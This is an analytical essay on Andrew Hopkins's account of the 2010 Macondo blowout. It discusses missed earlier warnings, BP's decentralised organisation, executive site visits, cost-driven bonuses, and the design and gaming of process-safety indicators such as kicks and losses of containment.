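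The people at Macondo could have learned from three earlier events. In one of them, about 18 months before the blowout, a BP well in the Caspian Sea leaked, apparently because of bad cement. BP evacuated 211 people from a platform and shut the field for months, but the engineers in the Gulf did not learn the lesson about cement.

On 23 December 2009, a Transocean crew finishing a well for Shell in the North Sea ran a negative pressure test, declared it a success and began replacing mud with seawater. The crew apparently stopped monitoring the well, and mud surged onto the rig floor before they could close the well. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that tested barriers can fail. On 14 April 2010, the company advised its North Sea crews not to be complacent about wells that had passed a test. Apparently neither warning reached the Deepwater Horizon, and a Transocean executive responsible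 for the rig learned of the incident only after the blowout.

The third event was a kick at Macondo itself on 8 March 2010, which the crew took 33 minutes to notice. BP had Halliburton remove one of the people responsible for the poor monitoring, and circulated a "lessons learned" document. It did not enter the event in its incident system or carry out the investigation its own rules required.

Decentralisation helps to explain why news from the Caspian and the North Sea didn't reach the Gulf, since Transocean was also organised in separate divisions. It doesn't explain why essentially the same crew again failed to monitor the well six weeks after its own mistake. Hopkins admits this and turns to how people learn. He argues that drillers learn mainly from the results of their own actions. A crew that relaxes after a successful test nearly always gets away with it, so they learn that relaxing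 is safe. Telling them not to be complacent is useless because they would have to ignore that experience.

This is a good explanation of why warnings fail, but it fits 8 March poorly, because bad monitoring did have an unpleasant result that day. Hopkins himself cites a nuclear plant manager who still remembered the date of a frightening incident many years later and thought it had changed his decisions. Hopkins answers that the crew were less vigilant in April because they believed the cement had sealed the well, a belief they did not have in March.

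Hopkins proposes several ways of getting people to learn before an accident happens. Companies can audit whether crews follow procedures and impose small but reliable penalties when they don't, as speeding fines do with drivers. They can also train people in simulators. BP promised simulators for Texas City's operators after 2005 but had not introduced them five years later. Someone among those who receive a lesson should be responsible for acting on it. Hopkins also advises asking staff, including senior managers, to study an accident and present it to colleagues, since people learn more by explaining a story than by hearing one. One company that took his advice had its vice-president for finance and its head of legal affairs speak about process safety. At another, hundreds of people joined a book club on accidents.

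These examples show that people took part, but Hopkins doesn't report whether they behaved differently afterwards. He gives a better example from an Australian air traffic control centre, where a controller made a harmless mistake. The managers knew the story of a mid-air collision over Europe five years earlier, recognised a similar error and took corrective action at once.

### Structure and culture

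The Chemical Safety Board said that BP had a "broken safety culture". Hopkins wants to know what produces a culture. The journalists Reed and Fitzgerald had written that finance was in BP's corporate DNA, while engineering principles dominated at its competitors. Hopkins replies in *Alguns relatos leigos sobre o acidente de Macondo* (2022) that this difference results from how the companies are organised. The idea is also the subject of his book *Organising for Safety* (2019), subtitled *How structure creates culture*. According to Monteiro and colleagues, technical experts have less influence in a decentralised company, so the quality of decisions falls, and over time poor decisions become normal.

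A 2025 tutorial from MIT treats values and deep assumptions as more basic than rules and practices, and warns that changing only rules and practices will have little lasting effect. But it also says that trying to change a culture without changing its surroundings is bound to fail. The National Academies take a middle position, that leaders' behaviour and organisational structures both shape culture. Hopkins's chapter on learning fits this position better than his subtitle does. If only people at the top can change the structure, and they do so only after an accident has made an impression on them, then their beliefs shape the structure as well as being shaped by it.

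### Was BP a rogue company?

Hopkins questions the claim in many popular books on the accident that BP was unusually reckless. The books' most striking figure is that between mid-2007 and early 2010 BP received 760 of the 761 citations that the US workplace safety agency issued to refiners for the gravest safety violations. Hopkins answers that all 760 were for Texas City and one other refinery, and that the agency had singled out BP's refineries after the Texas City explosion. He compares this to a police crackdown on speeding, which leads to more fines even if people drive no differently.

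Other comparisons make BP look more ordinary. A 2010 health and safety index that gave the most weight to deaths and leaks placed BP, Shell and Chevron in the bottom quarter of oil companies, and ExxonMobil in the quarter above. On a broader index, ExxonMobil was in the bottom quarter too. The head of the offshore regulator ranked BP near the top third of operators in the Gulf. Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell had also bought the same oil spill plan, including its references to walruses.

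Hopkins can consistently hold that BP was no more negligent than its rivals and that its structure was unusual, because careful people may still work in an organisation where engineers lose too many arguments. But his evidence that BP was no more negligent weakens his argument about its structure. If decentralisation is so dangerous, ExxonMobil, his model of centralisation, should do clearly better than BP on the broader index, and it doesn't. He could reply that disasters are too rare to show up in such an index. He also treats BP's disasters inconsistently. In the chapter on structure, he finds it hard to avoid linking Texas City, Thunder Horse, an Alaskan pipeline leak and Macondo to decentralisation, but in the chapter on popular accounts he says that listing BP's failures doesn't show it was worse than the others, since Shell and ExxonMobil had accidents too.

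The failures of Transocean and Halliburton count against any explanation based on BP alone. Hopkins regards Macondo as an accident of the whole industry, but his argument about organisational structure covers Transocean only in part, through the lost North Sea warning, and does not cover Halliburton. The North Sea incident is also awkward for his argument because it happened on a Shell well, and he contrasts Shell's structure with BP's.

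The journalist Tom Bergin, in *Spills and Spin* (2011), also argues that decentralisation let commercial pressure override engineering at BP. Hopkins takes most of his history of BP's structure from Bergin, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

The systems engineers Earl Boebert and James Blossom argue in *Deepwater Horizon* (2016) that the blowout emerged from a combination of individually innocuous corporate and engineering decisions. Hopkins agrees about the combination, but accepting a pressure of 1,400 psi in a supposedly sealed well was hardly innocuous. The disagreement matters for his remedy, which relies on senior engineers to overrule bad decisions. An engineer who reviewed a series of harmless-looking decisions separately might well approve them all.

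In September 2014 a US federal judge, Carl Barbier, found BP grossly negligent and Transocean and Halliburton negligent, and assigned them 67, 30 and 3 per cent of the fault. The ruling is much harsher on BP than Hopkins is, but it doesn't settle whether BP was worse than rivals such as ExxonMobil and Shell, because Barbier measured BP's conduct against its legal duties rather than against other companies' conduct.

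## What BP measured and rewarded, and what Hopkins would measure instead

About seven hours before the blowout, two executives from BP and two from Transocean flew out to the Deepwater Horizon on what the companies called a management visibility tour. One purpose was to congratulate the crew on its safety record. In the chapter *Visitas dos gestores* (2022), Hopkins describes this record as seven years without a lost-time injury, one that keeps a worker off the job. The CSB says the visitors were celebrating the rig's low rate of recordable injuries, a broader measure that includes any injury needing more than first aid.

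The visitors took safety seriously. One checked the harnesses that protect people working at height and found some without inspection marks. Another asked whether the crew had dealt with a slipping hazard found on another rig. They talked repeatedly about a campaign against hand injuries and falling objects. They also tried out a simulator on the bridge.

All four visitors had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Soon after arriving, they entered the drillers' cabin, where the crew was discussing how to run the negative pressure test. BP's representative told one visitor that the crew was having a little trouble setting it up but it was no big deal, and the two then chatted about company history. The senior Transocean visitor sensed that the drillers needed help, so he left the rig manager with them and led the others away to avoid distracting anyone. When he later asked whether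 the test had gone well, he got a thumbs-up. One visitor also spoke to the man pumping mud to the supply ship. They discussed the task's dangers to him, but not how anyone was measuring the flow. None of the four knew about Transocean's narrow escape in the North Sea four months earlier.

Hopkins explains this partly by what is easy to inspect. An inspector can check a harness tag at any time but has to catch behaviour while it is happening. The visitors also didn't want to disturb the work or undermine the rig's managers. Above all, both companies understood safety as preventing injuries. *O significado de segurança* shows that BP's drilling organisation in the Gulf had health and safety managers at two levels but no process safety specialist at either. One of these managers testified that his concern was whether pressing a button could hurt the person pressing it, not whether it might cause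 an explosion.

BP was willing to pay for personal safety. Days before the blowout, a crane load hurt a man's leg, and he needed only first aid. The well team leader still suggested stopping work for an hour or two, and his boss agreed. At about $1 million a day for the rig, that would cost some $40,000 to $80,000. Yet witnesses knew of no occasion when anyone had stopped work on the well itself for safety reasons, although everyone on board had the right to do so.

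### A better visit

Hopkins wants executives to prepare for a site visit by asking which major accidents could happen there, what is supposed to prevent them, and what work will be under way when they arrive. At Macondo, one visitor would have watched the pressure test and asked the crew to explain each step, while another looked at how the crew was monitoring the mud. He recommends that executives who don't know the technology bring an expert. One of the four visitors had received a briefing, but it covered matters such as drilling speed and apparently not blowouts.

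Hopkins also wants executives to listen to workers one at a time, without the local manager, and to ask open questions, such as whether people sometimes feel they have to take shortcuts. He describes a manager who, in under a year, gave more than a hundred awards, worth up to $1,000 each, to staff who had the courage to report bad news. One critic objected that inspecting people's work makes them less willing to confide. Hopkins replies that an executive can inspect and listen on the same visit, though perhaps not in the same conversation.

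Several readers of Hopkins's drafts thought visitors should not interrupt a crew at a critical moment. He answers that the crew spent more than an hour debating the test, so a visitor could have joined them as an observer without delaying the work.

It is less certain that this would have prevented the blowout. In *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011), Hopkins claims that if the visitors had paid attention to the well, they would "almost certainly have recognized the warning signs" and stopped the work. In his summary in the book, he calls this only possible. The clearest signs in the test came after 5 pm, so somebody would have had to stay with the crew for hours. The bladder effect might also have persuaded an executive, as it persuaded one of BP's representatives. Monitoring is the better example, because one question about the mud going to the supply ship would have revealed that nobody could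 measure the flow properly. The well was not yet flowing, but a reprimand that afternoon might have changed what the crew did in the evening.

### Paying for speed

BP treated safety as a matter of avoiding injuries, but it watched its spending in the Gulf closely, as Hopkins describes in the chapter *Escolhendo as medidas adequadas e fazendo com que elas sejam importantes* (2022), whose title means choosing the right measures and making them matter. The Macondo team updated its costs every day, compared the total with its budget, and held a weekly meeting on costs. A large group of analysts and cost engineers supported the team. Hopkins heard privately that the head of drilling in the Gulf twice had to explain to his boss why his office used a coffee that cost $70 a month more than another brand.

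BP also pressed its teams to drill faster. Before starting a well, a team would meet to "drill it on paper", dividing the work into steps and taking the fastest time BP had recorded for each. The total was the technical limit, the best time anyone could hope for. Since a team was very unlikely to match the record on every step, it was nearly always behind the limit. BP compared its drilling speed, measured in days per 10,000 feet (3 km), with that of other companies, and everyone wanted to be in the fastest quarter.

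These goals affected people's pay. Managers set targets for their subordinates that supported their own, and bonuses depended on the results. According to Tom Bergin, whom Hopkins cites, a bonus could add more than $100,000 to a senior drilling employee's salary of around $200,000. Bergin adds that other companies usually avoided targets for drilling speed because drilling very fast is dangerous. In one case raised at the inquiry, a BP representative pressed a driller to speed up, although the driller thought he was already going as fast as the rock allowed. Within days the bottom of the well gave way and mud escaped into the rock.

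The regulator's investigators looked at the appraisals of 13 BP employees and found that 12 recorded ways the employee had saved the company large sums. One employee had attached a spreadsheet showing savings of $490,000. The CSB adds that BP's vice-president for drilling and completions had several cost targets but no process safety goals, and that cuts had reduced the 2009 operating budget by about 10 per cent.

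None of this proves that anyone at Macondo made a particular decision to earn a bonus. The appraisals show that employees expected credit for saving money, but there are only thirteen of them, and Hopkins doesn't compare them with appraisals at other oil companies. One of BP's representatives on the rig insisted on repeating the pressure test, which took time. Hopkins reports that the National Commission's chief counsel accepted that the crew was under time pressure but doubted that the rig's schedule was a factor that evening. After the accident, BP's managers insisted that they had never sacrificed safety to save money. Hopkins finds this plausible because they meant personal safety.

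Hopkins's argument about bonuses doesn't require anyone to have consciously traded safety for savings. People who could earn a large bonus by saving money had no comparable reason to reduce the risk of a blowout, because their pay didn't depend on it. The CSB's review of performance contracts supports him. Staff connected with the well had goals for injury rates and for following rules or completing training, but none for continuous improvement in process safety.

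### From injuries to spills to leaks

BP had long included injury rates in its performance agreements. Neither these rates nor the number of deaths measured the risk of a blowout, but after the accident BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, told staff that both had been falling and called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend".

Transocean had the same problem with its bonuses. Safety counted for 20 per cent of an executive's bonus and financial results for 70 per cent, according to the CSB. The company measured safety by recordable injuries, by how severe its incidents could have been, and by heavy dropped objects. A recordable injury rate counts a death as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Eleven people died on Transocean's rig in 2010, but its formula produced a safety payout of 115 per cent for that year, and the company called 2010 its "best year in safety". A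 board committee cancelled the part based on the injury rate because of the deaths, which still left a payout of 67.4 per cent. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

For some time BP also used oil spills as an indicator of process safety, and its 2009 annual review mentioned no other indicator. Hopkins objects that oil is much less likely than gas to form an explosive cloud. Many of the releases came from burst hydraulic hoses, and BP's drillers called them leaks if the fluid stayed on the deck and spills if it reached the sea. Treating spills as more serious makes sense for pollution but not for fire, because oil on the deck is more likely to burn than oil in the water.

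James Baker's panel, which reviewed BP's refineries after Texas City, had given better advice in 2007. It recommended an indicator that combined fires, explosions, process-related injuries and losses of containment (escapes of material from pipes and vessels). It also recommended tying a significant part of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay to process safety targets. An independent expert who monitored BP's progress reported in March 2009 that he could not tell whether bonuses reflected process safety, and a year later he was still asking BP to set targets and hold managers to them. BP did not put such targets in its US refinery managers' contracts until 2011.

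The CSB had also called for new indicators after Texas City. In response, the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, published a standard, API 754, in April 2010, the month of the blowout. The standard sorts events into four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment that do serious harm or exceed a high threshold | A fire, or an escape of more than 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour |
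| 2 | Smaller losses of containment | An escape of more than 50 kg of flammable gas |
| 3 | Events that put a safety system to the test but stop short of tiers 1 and 2 | A pressure relief valve opens |
| 4 | How well the company carries out its safety routines | Staff complete their training on schedule |

BP adopted API's definitions in 2010 and began to include loss of containment in the pay agreements of its most senior managers. Hopkins thinks this was sensible for refineries and production platforms but of almost no use on a drilling rig. Gas often comes up from the rock during drilling, especially in shale, and the crew normally vents it into the air. The gas can be dangerous, but it isn't a sign of a coming blowout, and nobody can realistically estimate its weight, as API's thresholds require. In *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, a working paper for the CSB, Hopkins quotes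 a witness from the Deepwater Horizon who said gas alarms had become so frequent that "I didn't even hear them anymore". BP's drillers did not report these gas releases as losses of containment.

A senior BP executive admitted after the accident that he had associated process safety with production platforms and thought of safety on drilling rigs as a matter of injuries. Hopkins suggests that this may explain why BP's disaster in the Gulf happened on a drilling rig, since managers of production platforms had process safety targets and managers of drilling did not. This is doubtful because API published its definitions only in the month of the accident, so pay based on them had hardly had time to make production platforms safer. BP may have set production managers other targets earlier, but Hopkins's source for their targets is a private communication. BP had also concluded in 2008 that its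 staff in the Gulf, in production as well as drilling, did not fully understand process safety hazards.

### One event or a hundred

Hopkins's choice of indicators depends on whether events happen often enough for a change in their number to be meaningful. If a site's losses of containment rise from one to two from one year to the next, its managers can't conclude that safety has got worse, but they can if the number rises from 100 to 200.

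Suppose a site averages one such event a year, its safety does not change, and the events are independent. The number of events in a year then follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare random events. The probability of no events is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the probability of exactly one is the same. Chance alone therefore produces two or more events in about 26 per cent of years (1 − 2/e). If the average were 100, the typical random variation would be only about 10 (the square root of 100), so chance would practically never produce 200.

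Blowouts are too rare to pass this test. The regulator's study counted 39 blowouts in the Gulf between 1992 and 2006, or 2.6 a year. At that average, about one year in eight would have five or more even if nothing had changed. A regulator who saw the number double in one year could not tell whether drilling had become more dangerous.

### Counting what comes before a blowout

Hopkins therefore looks for precursor events, which come shortly before a disaster in the causal chain but happen often enough to count. He found a good example at an oil company that most feared one of its tanker trucks crashing and burning. The company first planned to count how often drivers broke the speed limit, but its data recorders showed that some of the most dangerous moments happened below the limit. It counted hard braking instead, which showed when a driver was losing control of the situation.

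For blowouts, the obvious precursor is a kick. A single well may have too few kicks to be informative, but a company can count its kicks over a year and try to reduce them. Transocean recorded 71 worldwide in 2009, according to the CSB. By the same arithmetic as above, chance alone would be unlikely to change that number by about a third from one year to the next, but could easily change it by a tenth. BP recorded its kicks, but did not show its managers in the Gulf the trend or set them targets for reducing kicks.

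Some people object that difficult wells have more kicks, so a simple count would penalise companies that drill them. Hopkins suggests adjusting for this with an existing index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity, based on factors such as depth.

He also proposes measuring how long crews take to notice a kick. The crew at Macondo took 33 minutes on 8 March 2010 and about 40 on the night of the blowout. Instruments record the data automatically. BP and Transocean already simulated kicks without warning, perhaps once a week, to see how quickly crews responded. The results could show how well each rig was prepared.

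Cement failures, which started 18 of the 39 blowouts in the regulator's study, are another possible measure. Counting the two earlier failures at Macondo as warnings of a blowout would have challenged the team's view of bad cement as a purely commercial risk. Hopkins advised the US regulator to make companies report all three measures, along with gas alarms. Unlike the United States, Norway and Australia already required companies to report every kick.

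Response time is the most relevant of these measures to Macondo, since a faster response might have stopped the blowout. But BP had known since March that this crew was slow to respond. Publishing a figure would have helped only if someone senior had a reason to improve it, which is why Hopkins insists on making measures matter.

### How people game a measure

When pay depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving safety, for example by discouraging reports or reclassifying events. Companies do this with lost-time injuries, and they could do it with losses of containment, because somebody has to estimate the weight released, using the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole. A kick is harder to hide or reclassify. Tier 4 measures are especially easy to game. If a manager's bonus depends on carrying out audit recommendations on time, he can finish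 more of them by doing each one less thoroughly. Hopkins therefore prefers to base senior managers' pay on precursor events, which also leaves managers free to find the best way of reducing the risk.

To counter underreporting, Hopkins would give senior managers and front-line workers different incentives. Senior managers can reduce the number of events, so they should earn more when that number falls. The company relies on front-line workers for reports, so they should receive a small payment for each event they report and no bonus that depends on a low number of events. Reports would then increase while the actual number of events fell.

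Transocean's experience suggests that this would be difficult. The company required everyone on its rigs to hand in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Workers told the CSB that the quota produced pointless observations and that safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than their content. Some were afraid to write honest cards because they had seen people lose their jobs over a bad one. Hopkins partly avoids pointless reports by paying only for clearly defined events. But he doesn't deal with the conflict created when workers report to managers whose bonuses shrink with every report. A small payment would do little to protect a worker from a boss who doesn't want to hear about problems.

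### Indicators after Macondo

In 2011 BP announced new drilling indicators that would count kicks, overdue repairs to critical equipment, wells with failed safety valves and approved departures from its engineering standards. Hopkins welcomed the list, but BP did not disclose which measures, if any, would affect pay. He particularly wanted targets for approved departures, because such targets would help engineering authorities resist commercial pressure. A high number of departures can mean that managers are seeking exceptions to save money or that the standards don't suit the work. At Macondo, BP had approved 13 departures from its drilling standards, which it supposedly allowed only in exceptional circumstances. The CSB found that several arose because the standards did not suit deepwater wells.

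The industry extended API's four tiers to oil and gas production in 2011. A British industry group then drafted tier 3 indicators for drilling, including any time a well lacks two sound barriers. The Center for Offshore Safety, which US companies founded after the accident, put every loss of well control in its most serious category and published its members' combined figures from 2013 onwards.

The US regulator moved more slowly. In February 2011 it required companies to report a set of figures they had previously supplied voluntarily, but these mainly covered injuries, oil spills and breaches of environmental rules. In 2015 it added a scheme for reporting near misses anonymously.
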